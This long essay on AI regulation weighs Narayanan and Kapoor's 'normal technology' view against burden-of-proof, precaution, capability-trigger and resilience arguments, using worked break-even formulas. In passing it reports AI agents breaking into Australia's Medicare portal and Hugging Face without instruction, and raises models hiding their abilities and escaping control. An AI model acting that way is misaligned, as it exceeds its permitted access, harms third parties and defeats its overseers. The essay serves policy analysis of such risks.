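Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think regulators shouldn't worry about how fast models improve. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. They distinguish inventing a method, such as the large language model, from turning it into useful products. People and firms then have to adopt those products, and adoption has to spread through the economy, which Narayanan and Kapoor call diffusion. They think most of AI's benefits and risks come from its use. If they are right, regulators only have to keep up with diffusion, however fast invention becomes.

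Electricity is the main historical example in "AI as Normal Technology". For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little for productivity, because factories gained much from them only after owners redesigned the whole building around production lines. That required new layouts, different training and more freedom for workers, which people had to work out by experiment. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because each version had to be safe enough to drive before it could collect the data for the next.

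Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime or child abuse, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A newer tool, sold by the health software company Epic, was supposed to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after suspecting sepsis.

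They also think that figures on how many people use AI exaggerate its effects. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but its use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. These numbers are out of date, because people now use AI a good deal more and for longer tasks, but trying a tool is still different from reorganising work around it.

#### Their view of regulation

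Narayanan and Kapoor accept a large role for regulation, which already slows the use of AI in dangerous settings through agencies such as the FDA. They want governments to write new rules as new dangers appear, and cite the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices to which automated trading probably contributed. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast. This reactive approach worked because the markets had survived the crash and could reopen.

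They worry less than Musk does about companies racing each other. Companies in mining, aviation and meatpacking raced to cut corners on safety until regulation made them bear the costs. Among makers of self-driving cars, Waymo was the most careful and did best, while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. They concede that social media went worse, because its harms are much harder to trace to a product than a car crash is.

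Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions with disastrous results, a speculative risk because further research might show that the true risk is zero. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but later measurements ruled out an impact that year. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to try out an AI system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before giving it control of a factory.

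In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that AI's role in AI research would probably increase gradually, with no single moment at which it began to improve itself. There has been no such moment so far, and METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself. But METR's estimate that the pace doubled in about a year, mostly because of AI, is quicker than "gradual" suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that METR measured the tasks that are easiest to grade, and that they had warned against judging AI's real usefulness from such tasks.

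### When is an intervention extraordinary?

Slow diffusion protects society mainly from accidents and sudden unemployment, and much less from people who want to cause harm. Narayanan and Kapoor addressed that problem in a 2026 essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson agreed with them about jobs but thought AI's dangers could justify extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from selling some of their products.

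Narayanan and Kapoor give three marks of an extraordinary intervention. It restricts an activity because of expected harm rather than harm that has happened, it falls on people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal government, for instance through an emergency declaration. A measure need not have all three, but the more it has, the better its justification must be. They add that a restriction is harder to justify if something less restrictive would work.

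The marks are useful because they separate measures that people often lump together. Here they are applied to five:

| Measure | Acts on expected harm | Burdens people not directly responsible | Bypasses normal lawmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US drug law of 1938 | Yes, for each new drug | No | No |
| A presidential order banning the release of any model without approval, to prevent misuse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
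| The US order of June 2026 | Yes | Hardly, since it is voluntary | Yes |
| A statute requiring suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA | Yes | Yes | No |
| A statute requiring developers to contain their own AI agents | Yes | No | No |

Screening DNA orders has two of the marks, though Narayanan and Kapoor recommend it. They could fairly answer that screening costs little and happens close to the harm. A duty on developers to contain their own agents has only one of the marks. If an agent breaks into a government website during training, nobody is more responsible than the developer, who built it, ran it and could have stopped it. By these standards, rules against loss of control are easier to justify than rules against misuse, even though Narayanan and Kapoor consider loss of control the more speculative danger.

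#### The price of restricting access

They mainly argue against nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. These include licences to build or distribute models, bans on open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and export controls on hardware. Nuclear weapons show how much effort nonproliferation can take. Stopping their spread has required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it was feasible only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make.

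Narayanan and Kapoor think AI has no equivalent of uranium. The techniques are widely known, training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep a dangerous ability out of circulation, a government would have to control open-weight models, then ordinary paid access, and eventually perhaps what research people could publish. They ask anyone who favours extraordinary measures to say where those measures would stop.

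They also think that restriction makes society more fragile. If only a few companies are allowed to build powerful models, thousands of products will depend on each model, and a flaw in one will affect all the products that use it. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s partly because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Fewer companies would also mean fewer researchers with the deep access to models that safety research needs.

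### Resilience and three precedents

Narayanan and Kapoor instead prefer resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm, adapt and recover, whatever the source. Their 2025 essay draws on the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, who classed resilience, like liability, as an *ex post* approach. Narayanan and Kapoor think it combines action before and after harm, since people have to prepare in advance to limit the damage. Resilience includes reducing both the severity of harm and the chance that a shock, such as the theft of a powerful model, leads to harm at all.

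They sort the measures into four groups. The first contains general measures, such as protecting the free press and fair labour markets. The second builds capacity, for example by hiring technical experts into government and requiring developers of high-stakes systems to be more open. The third includes early-warning systems, accident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They think all of these are worth having whatever AI turns out to be. The fourth includes promoting competition and open models, which they admit might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would go ahead with these measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

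#### Cybersecurity

The early internet exposed its users to new kinds of attacks. Worms did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. Companies responded by paying outsiders to report flaws, building safer browsers and operating systems, and getting better at releasing fixes. Governments did not restrict access to computers. For years, programs called fuzzers, which bombard software with unusual inputs to see what breaks, have found flaws on a scale no human could match. They were free to everyone, including attackers, but defenders gained more because they knew their own systems better and could fix the flaws they found.

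This is good evidence that wide access to a powerful tool can favour defence. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that attackers had the advantage for a while and that government action could plausibly have reduced the harm. They expect AI to upset the balance again, with schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies most exposed. A fuzzer also only finds weaknesses, which a person must then turn into an attack, whereas OpenAI's agent found the weakness in Australia's Medicare portal and broke in without anybody telling it to.

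#### Encryption

The American government once tried to restrict encryption, which scrambles messages so only the intended reader can understand them, because criminals could use it to hide from the police. It controlled exports, proposed a built-in way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid most of this. Online banking and shopping now depend on encryption, so lasting restrictions could have done far more harm than they prevented.

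After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to publish any information online about how to make bombs. Lawmakers narrowed the restriction before passing it, and the final law covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

These examples support a general suspicion of bans on useful technology. They are less relevant to existential risk, because the worst that encryption could do was help criminals hide, and nobody seriously thought that one mistaken release of encryption software might end humanity.

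#### Biosecurity

AI might help a terrorist learn how to make a biological weapon, but the terrorist would still need materials, special equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus defences on these later stages. Suppliers could screen orders for synthetic DNA, authorities could track dangerous materials, and trusted experts could try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help to find gaps in the defences. These measures also work against people who do not use AI.

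Biological threats are harder to defend against than software threats, however. A company that finds a software flaw with AI can often repair it and send the repair to millions of machines, but after a laboratory identifies a new virus, a vaccine still has to be designed, tested, manufactured and given to billions of people. Screening also depends on nearly every supplier taking part, since an attacker needs only one that does not. These are reasons to invest in biosecurity early and heavily, as Narayanan and Kapoor want, but also to doubt that the history of computer worms is a good guide to pandemics.

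### How much time defenders need

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting access buys at most a few months and that governments should therefore concentrate on resilience. A simple calculation shows how the two work together. Let d be the number of months defenders need to repair their systems once they have a powerful new model, and h their head start before attackers can use something equally good. Attackers then have an advantage for

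d − h

months, or not at all if h is at least as large as d.

Suppose a country's hospitals need ten months to secure their systems and have a four-month head start on attackers. They are exposed for six months. Giving defenders another month of early access would cut that to five, while better-funded security teams that worked twice as fast would cut it to one. Doing both would close the gap. This invented example illustrates why Narayanan and Kapoor put resilience first but also see some value in the American scheme of voluntary early testing, which they consider a mild intervention that could give defenders more time.

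Faster progress in AI would leave the hospitals exposed for longer. If the developers of open-weight models also doubled their pace, they would make the same progress in two months instead of four, and the hospitals would be exposed for eight months. AI could speed up repairs as well, but hospitals have to buy the tools, train staff and replace old machines. The slow diffusion that delays AI's economic effects also delays its use in defence, and as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note, an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change.

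They also acknowledge that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and that the US federal government is not known for being good at this. Decades of accumulated procedures and veto points have made it slow, so resilience also has trouble keeping pace with AI. Restricting a few AI companies is easier, because a president can often do it alone and the burden falls on the companies that create the risk. In the 2025 essay they note the old complaint that governments invest far too little in protecting against civilisational risks such as pandemics. They argue that governments should learn to do this ordinary work, because those that don't will be forced into more onerous and less effective measures.

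### Inside the laboratory

The argument from slow diffusion fails most clearly for internal deployment, because a company can use its own model without waiting for any hospital or factory to adopt it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and says that this trend, taken far enough, leads to a system that could design its own successor. METR needed data on unreleased models to see the acceleration clearly. A model could therefore become much more capable and gain a good deal of access to the company's computers before the public had any experience of it.

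Narayanan and Kapoor expect an organisation to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. But the first task an AI developer hands over to AI is training and evaluating the next model, which is also one of the most consequential. The 2026 incidents at OpenAI happened at this stage.

They would probably answer that the control methods they recommend also work inside a laboratory. Engineers can give each agent only the access it needs, monitor what it does and make its actions reversible. They also think the main defences against a misaligned system, like those against a human attacker, are in the systems it might attack. The Medicare breach partly supports this, since the agent got in only where it found a weakness. Making every public website secure would also help against criminals.

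But it would also be slow, and keeping agents off the live internet during training would have protected all of those websites at once. Such a rule avoids most of the objections to nonproliferation, because it does not concentrate the market by limiting who may build AI, and it would still be useful after a rival caught up a few months later. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when people disagree deeply, a policy should be acceptable to people with different values and still be useful if its main assumption proves wrong. This rule would meet that standard, since even someone who thought human extinction was a fantasy could support it because of the hospital data.

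### Where there is nothing to recover

Resilience includes preparing for a shock and recovering from it. An existential catastrophe by definition rules out recovery, but preparation can still help, though how much depends on how the catastrophe would come about.

| Route | What preparation could do | What could recover afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Stop some attacks, detect outbreaks early, protect essential workers | Society, if enough people survive |
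| Sudden loss of control | Limit what an AI system can reach and keep it easy to shut down | Nothing, once nobody can shut it down |
| Permanent dictatorship | Protect courts, elections and the press, and spread access to AI | Nothing, while the regime lasts |
| Gradual disempowerment | Protect people's income and political influence | A good deal, if people act before they lose that influence |
| Accumulating damage | Strengthen weak institutions before the final shock | Depends on how far society has collapsed |

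Resilience seems most valuable when damage accumulates, because a society that repairs itself after each disruption never becomes weak enough for the next one to destroy it. Resilience could also let humanity survive a pandemic that would otherwise have ended civilisation. Laws that only restrict AI models would not stop a terrorist who could cause such a pandemic without AI.

A sudden loss of control is different because the outcome depends entirely on what people did beforehand, and only the developer can take some of the necessary precautions. A power company can disconnect its controls from the internet, but it cannot find out whether a developer's model is hiding its abilities. Resilience in the rest of society might slow an out-of-control system down, perhaps by enough for someone to shut it off. If that failed, no fund, court or emergency service could repair the damage.

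Narayanan and Kapoor would probably question the premise, because they doubt that an AI system can be much more capable than people who also have AI to help them, in any sense that matters for control. They also think that society can prevent even very capable systems from gaining much power. They would add that strict licensing could make a permanent dictatorship more likely by leaving very few people in control of the most powerful technology. This is a serious objection to licensing only a few developers, but a much weaker one to requiring existing developers to control what they build.

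Narayanan and Kapoor allow for exceptions to their optimism. They write that one company might become so powerful that its failure could "take down civilization with it", and they leave military AI out of their analysis because so much of it is secret. They offer their account as the median outcome, without putting a probability on it. Someone could agree that AI will most likely turn out to be a normal technology and still want precautions in case it does not, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. But Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can reliably estimate the chance that it does not.

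### Commitments that depend on what a model can do

A government could write a rule now that takes effect only when AI reaches a certain level of capability. Under a capability-triggered commitment, also called an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have specified safeguards in place, or to stop, if tests show that a model can do a specified dangerous thing. Several frontier developers have adopted such policies since 2023, and a law could make them compulsory.

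A rule that takes effect only if AI models develop dangerous abilities addresses both halves of Collingridge's dilemma. Legislators agree on the rule while the industry is still easy to change, but it imposes costs only if the danger becomes visible. People who disagree about the future can also agree on such a rule, because someone who expects AI to stay harmless should expect the rule never to take effect and to cost little. And because the rule depends on models' abilities rather than a date, it takes effect sooner if progress speeds up.

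Keeping pace with AI depends on somebody noticing in time that a model has crossed a risk threshold, and Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how hard that can be. The company's safety policy includes thresholds for how much AI speeds up AI research. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this speedup, partly because of weaknesses in a survey, including its sample size. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company's next report that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low. But the review, which came 113 days after that date, found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold by then.

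In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. An outside evaluator with unusual access had just published a contrary reading of Anthropic's earlier report. Most companies have never had such an evaluator.

#### Where to set the trigger

The trigger has to come well before the danger, and faster progress means that it must come earlier still. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at level C on some scale of ability. Models improve by g points a month, it takes m months to confirm that one has crossed the trigger, and s months to put the safeguards in place. The trigger should then be no higher than

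C − g × (m + s)

Suppose models become dangerous at 100 points and gain two points a month. If confirming a problem takes four months and putting safeguards in place takes another five, the trigger should be at 82. If progress doubles to four points a month, the trigger should be at 64. A developer that left it at 82 would reach the dangerous level in four and a half months, leaving only half a month after confirmation for safeguards that take five.

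Real abilities do not fall on a neat scale, and the level at which they become dangerous is a guess. Measurement may also be getting harder. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". If tests become less precise, a careful regulator has to lower the trigger further and impose safeguards on more models that would have been harmless. The rule then begins to resemble the ordinary advance regulation it was supposed to avoid.

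It also matters who runs the tests and what happens when a model fails. A company that tests its own models has an incentive to find that they fall just below the threshold, and it can rewrite a voluntary policy when the threshold becomes inconvenient. The American order of June 2026 partly provides a government alternative by directing agencies to define the level of hacking ability at which a model falls under the framework. An analysis on Just Security calls this a sturdy foundation for reviewing frontier models, weakened by the administration's refusal to make the review binding. Developers can learn whether their models exceed the benchmark, but it is classified, so the public cannot judge whether it is set at the right level.

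### Regulation that gathers information first

If early regulation is risky because lawmakers know too little, they can begin by requiring information. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this, and they judge a policy partly by the evidence it would produce. Governments could require developers to report accidents, and could legally protect employees who reveal dangers and independent researchers who test models for faults. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a leading database of AI incidents relies on news reports, so it includes only failures that journalists found interesting. Researchers also know very little about how criminals use AI.

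Such rules cost developers little, and legislators can support them without having a view on extinction. They would also shorten the delay between a failure and a response. For example, a legal duty to report within days would have removed most of OpenAI's four-week delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach. The rules fit the sequence Musk describes, in which an agency that studies AI comes before one that stops it.

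Information does not reduce the danger by itself, and waiting for more can become an excuse to do nothing. To prevent this, a legislature could require reports for two years and order the regulator to propose safety rules at the end, or let the regulator impose them sooner if the reports showed that models had crossed a set level. The information also has to reach someone who can act on it. METR saw a great deal of Anthropic's internal data because the company invited it to, and Anthropic then decided which parts to make public, saying that the rest might help other developers move faster. A regulator with a legal right to the same data would not need an invitation and could still keep the sensitive parts from competitors.

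## Who should bear the burden of proof

A regulator could have all of a company's data and still be unable to tell whether a model is safe, so the law needs a rule for deciding such cases. The party that bears the burden of proof must produce the evidence, and loses if the evidence is insufficient. Under the 1906 drug law the government bore this burden, and so lost the Banbar case. By the time of thalidomide the drug company bore it, so Frances Kelsey could refuse the application without having to show that the drug was dangerous.

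The standard of proof is how much evidence the law requires, which is a separate question from who must provide it. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while civil courts usually ask only which side is more likely to be right. A law that put the burden on AI developers could set the standard so low that every company met it, or so high that none could, which would amount to a ban.

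### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can err by blocking an AI model that would have been safe or by permitting one that turns out to be fatal. In other fields, institutions choose which mistake to risk by comparing the harm each would cause. The philosopher Huw Price, in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), quotes Heather Douglas's examples of an emergency room and a court. Doctors treat many people for heart attacks they are not having, because sending home someone who is having one could be fatal. Criminal courts put the burden of proof on the prosecution and let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse.

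If a regulator blocks a safe AI model, society loses the model's benefits for as long as the block lasts. The regulator can reverse the decision later, although that won't help anyone who died waiting for a cure. If the regulator permits a model that causes an existential catastrophe, nobody can correct the mistake. This difference is the main reason for placing the burden of proof on developers, though it doesn't settle how heavy that burden should be.

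### The break-even rule

Suppose a model would bring society a benefit B but has a probability p of causing a loss L. Blocking it gains and loses nothing. Permitting it is worth, on average,

B − p × L

The regulator should therefore permit the model if B is greater than p × L, and the highest probability of disaster it should tolerate is

p = B / L

If the benefit is $1 trillion and the loss is $1,000 trillion, the limit is one in 1,000. If the loss is $80 quadrillion, Weil's valuation of the lives of everyone alive, the limit falls to one in 80,000.

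Strictly, p is how much permitting the model raises the probability of catastrophe. If a rival abroad will release an equally dangerous model next month whatever the regulator does, blocking this one prevents much less harm than the formula suggests. The rule also values a gamble at its average result. Most people would pay extra to avoid a small chance of losing everything, so for them the limit should be lower.

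The rule can place a burden of proof on developers without mentioning one. Suppose one expert puts the risk from a model at 0.01 per cent and another puts it at 1 per cent, and the regulator thinks each is equally likely to be right. The average is about 0.5 per cent, five times the limit of 0.1 per cent, so the regulator should refuse. It should permit the model only if the developer can convince it that the more optimistic expert is at least 91 per cent likely to be right. If the possible loss were only $10 trillion, the limit would be 10 per cent, and the regulator should permit the model even if it were certain that the more pessimistic expert was right.

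### When waiting brings information

The discussion so far has assumed that the regulator must decide now or never, but it can often wait and learn more. *Metis AI* (2026) summarises two relevant results from economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, keeping the ability to choose differently later has value, which they called quasi-option value. Dixit and Pindyck (1994) compared making an irreversible commitment to exercising a financial option, since both give up the chance to wait. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) explains that a company should therefore generally require more than a positive expected profit before making an investment it cannot undo.

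Suppose the same model, worth $1 trillion, has a 0.05 per cent risk of causing the $1,000 trillion loss. It passes the break-even test, and releasing it now is worth $0.5 trillion on average. But suppose also that a year's delay would cost only $0.1 trillion, and that a year of research would certainly reveal the danger if there is one. Waiting is then worth about $0.9 trillion, because society keeps most of the benefit and avoids the disaster. The regulator should wait, even though releasing the model now would be better than blocking it for good.

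Research may also miss the danger. If c is the cost of the delay and d is the chance that research would reveal a real danger, waiting is better than releasing now when p is above roughly

c / (d × L)

| Chance that a year of research would reveal a real danger | Waiting beats immediate release if the risk is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 0.02% |
| 20% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 0.1% |

If research during a pause has a 10 per cent chance of finding the danger, waiting no longer has an advantage, because a model with a risk above 0.1 per cent fails the break-even test anyway. This calculation assumes that the research raises no false alarms. People who call for a pause therefore also need to explain what anyone would learn during it.

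#### Learning from use

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a regulator who can learn about a technology by waiting or by letting people use it. Waiting delays the benefits, while scaling the technology up may commit people to a danger they cannot reverse. The developer may know more than the regulator, and it either cares less than society does about the harm or gains more from success.

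Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, in the worst case, the regulator can do no better than impose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the developer may scale the technology in each period. The regulator adjusts the cap as it learns, and the developer may choose any pace below it. If the developer goes more slowly than the cap allows, it has probably learned something worrying, and society, which is more cautious than the developer, would want it to slow down too. When the number of technology levels is finite, the speed limit is also the only policy that both has this worst-case guarantee and gives the regulator no reason to abandon it later. Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), reached a similar result, with developers free to experiment up to a hard limit.

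The "worst case" here covers what the developer might know and want. The regulator still starts with a probability that the technology is dangerous, so the proof doesn't settle the argument about that probability or show where the cap should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Their judgment is also subject to survivorship bias.

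A small trial can be a good compromise between release and delay, but *Pilot Early, Commit Late* repeats a warning from Adner and Levinthal that a series of steps preserves an option only if the possible loss is limited and somebody can really decide to stop. A drug trial with a hundred volunteers meets both conditions, but a trial of an AI system that might copy itself to other computers may not.

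In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should adopt a risky new technology gradually while it learns about the dangers. If the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, a higher growth rate makes slower adoption best.

### Versions of the precautionary principle

Lawyers usually discuss these questions under the precautionary principle, which grew out of environmental law in the 1980s. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) traces its main forms. The best-known wording, from the Rio Declaration of 1992, is a weak form that few people would disagree with. Under it, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage.

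The World Charter for Nature, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1982, states a strong version of the precautionary principle, under which an activity should not go ahead if its possible harmful effects are not fully understood. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticised the strong version in *Laws of Fear* (2005), but accepted a narrower Anti-Catastrophe Principle for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. In those cases, Sunstein thinks, regulators need less evidence than usual to act and should leave a large margin of safety, while choosing the cheapest measures that work.

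Maximin, a rule from decision theory, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

| Rule | General form | Applied to a new AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Weak precaution | Uncertainty does not excuse inaction | The regulator may require safeguards before anyone has proved a danger |
| Strong precaution | No activity until people understand its effects | The developer must prove the model harmless |
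| Anti-Catastrophe Principle | Guard against catastrophes of unknown probability, at the lowest cost | The regulator requires the cheapest effective safeguards against catastrophe and handles lesser faults in the usual way |
| Maximin | Choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad | The regulator blocks the model if release might end humanity and blocking it could not |

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, ignores probabilities, so a one in a trillion chance of extinction counts as much as an even chance. It also provides no basis for choosing between options whose worst outcomes are equally bad. Blocking a model could end as badly as releasing it, since it might leave humanity without a vaccine that would have stopped an engineered pandemic. John Rawls, the philosopher who made maximin famous, thought it suited only unusual situations in which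 people cannot judge the probabilities and care little about gaining more than the guaranteed minimum. The probability of AI catastrophe may be that hard to judge, but most people care a good deal about what AI could do for them.

Druzin and colleagues argue that precaution is already a general principle of international law and obliges states to regulate existential risk from AI. Courts have been more careful. In 2010 the International Court of Justice considered a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on a shared river. It found that a precautionary approach might help in interpreting their treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues concede that reversing it does not yet have enough international support. Governments still have some freedom to act while scientists disagree. In a case about asbestos, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body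 held that a country may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from qualified and respected sources.

Bostrom warns that burden-of-proof rules easily become too simple, and his warning applies well to the strong version, which demands full understanding of a model. Nobody fully understands how any large AI model works, so this rule would forbid a model that can only draft emails along with one that could help someone make a virus.

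### How little evidence should be enough to worry?

Price argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. The essay is partly a reply to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and concentrate on present risks. Price thinks the editors could responsibly dismiss the danger only after considering how likely they were to be wrong and how certain they needed to be, given the stakes.

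The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 shows what can happen when the burden of proof falls on the wrong side. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the booster rockets, argued for hours that it was too cold to launch. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and seven astronauts died. In effect, the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe, when NASA should have had to show that it was safe. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, but the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted put the risk at about 1 in 100.

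For AI that might threaten the species, Price suggests the risk in commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit. For a model worth $1 trillion, the break-even rule gives that limit only if the possible loss is $10 quintillion, 125 times Weil's figure for everyone alive. The limit would be far too strict for someone who counts only living people, though someone who also counts future generations might accept it.

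The argument supports taking a risk seriously more strongly than it supports bans. Suppose again that the possible loss is $1,000 trillion. A safeguard that costs $100 million is worth having if it lowers the risk by at least one in 10 million. Blocking a model worth $1 trillion is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by at least one in a thousand, a reduction 10,000 times as large. A developer that refuses a cheap safeguard, such as keeping agents off the live internet during training, should therefore have to show that it would be useless, but someone who wants to halt all AI development has to meet a much heavier burden of proof.

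### Who holds the information

In 1995 New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to re-examine its earlier case against French nuclear testing in the Pacific. The court declined, but Judge Weeramantry dissented. He argued that when damage may be irreversible, the burden of proof should fall on the party causing the danger, because that party may hold most of the information about it. Druzin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI developers.

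Placing the burden of proof on developers fits what happened in 2026. OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach from its own records, and METR could measure Anthropic's progress only because the company let it in. Who bears the burden also affects what a company tries to find out. A developer that must produce evidence before it can sell a model has a reason to test it. If the developer can sell the model unless somebody proves it dangerous, it has a reason not to look for dangers, which is the problem Ramakrishnan warned about with liability.

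But if Weil is right that developers do not yet know how to build safe systems, shifting the burden of proof to them will reveal little and only delay the release of their models. Requiring that an AI product's potential adverse effects be fully understood before it goes on sale, as Druzin and colleagues conclude we should, would then keep every frontier model off the market indefinitely.

The companies also have a strong interest in the result. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that under current safety frameworks, the developer chooses which risks to consider, sets the thresholds and decides whether its own safeguards are good enough. It acknowledges that practice is changing and that independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Still, a company that both produces and judges the evidence bears little burden of proof. Under American drug law, the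 manufacturer pays for the trials, and the FDA decides whether they are good enough.

### The dangers of delay

Sunstein's main objection to the strong precautionary principle is that it leads to paralysis, "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". Releasing a powerful model might cause a catastrophe, but so might withholding it, if the model would have prevented a pandemic. Nobody has proved that delay is harmless, so a regulator that took the strong principle literally would have to forbid delay too.

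This defeats the strong principle, at least in its literal form. A regulator can avoid the problem by weighing the probabilities of the dangers on both sides. If delaying a model lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points and raises the risk of other catastrophes by 0.1, the delay still makes people safer.

Experts do not expect those other dangers to dominate if AI advances quickly. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a panel about catastrophes that would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Assuming AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work by 2030, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 15 per cent from any cause and 10 per cent from AI. If AI were still just a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert attributed only about 30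 per cent of the total risk to it.

#### Cures that arrive late

Delay also makes people wait longer for things that would help them. The same panel's forecasts for rapid AI progress include over a million fewer deaths from diseases that medicine cannot now eradicate and a ten-year rise in life expectancy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The legal scholar John McGinnis argues that AI's benefits are certain, whereas experts do not agree that existential risks exist. Druzin and colleagues quote his conclusion that there is "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for those risks now. He would wait until regulators know more.

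Legal uncertainty can also discourage invention. Gans (2024) cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after a possible extension of product liability. Nobody can name the patients who would have received the implants that companies never developed, so regulators can easily overlook them.

The harm from delaying AI can be roughly estimated. Suppose AI would save a million lives a year and a rule delays it by one year, so a million people die whom AI would have saved. With 8 billion people alive, the delay saves as many lives on average if it lowers the chance of extinction by one in 8,000. If AI would prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, a much more optimistic assumption, the delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about one in 130 to save as many lives as it loses.

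Someone who expects AI to end disease, and doubts that a year's delay would make it much safer, has good reason to oppose the delay. This calculation leaves out future generations, and including them would strengthen the case for waiting. But it includes the people who would die during the delay, and any fair argument for precaution must include them too. Fewer people would die during the delay if most of the cures came from models that could already meet the safety requirement.

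### Very small probabilities

If the possible loss is large enough, a tiny probability can seem to justify anything. In an essay for the technology think tank IEET, the sociologist Steve Fuller compares reasoning about existential risk to Pascal's wager, in which the threat of eternal damnation is supposed to make you believe in God however much you doubt that God exists. Fuller thinks people lack the power to annihilate humanity and are able to recover from their mistakes, and he would rather prepare to rebuild after a disaster.

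The problem is worst if the loss is infinite. The highest tolerable risk, B / L, is then zero, and the regulator has to forbid everything, including delay. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that engineers usually assess risk by combining the probability of a hazard with its severity, and that this method has the same problem with existential catastrophe. It recommends a principle from British safety law, that a company must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". The company has to keep adding safeguards while they are worth their cost, but it does not have to reduce the risk to zero. The regulator can therefore avoid forbidding everything, but a model could still be very dangerous after its developer had done everything practicable, so the law also needs an upper limit on risk.

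Small probabilities are less troublesome when the loss is finite. Suppose somebody claims that an ordinary translation program has a one in a quadrillion chance of killing everyone. If that loss is valued at $80 quadrillion, the expected loss is $80, and no regulator should ban the program over it. Counting future people could make the loss 10 million times as large, which would raise the expected loss to $800 million. Anyone who uses such large numbers should have to explain how the disaster would happen, because nobody can tell a one in a quadrillion chance from one a thousand times smaller.

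Many experts put the chance of catastrophe from advanced AI above one in a hundred. That is too high for a fair comparison with Pascal's wager, which would fit an estimate like one in a billion.

### Can anyone estimate the risk?

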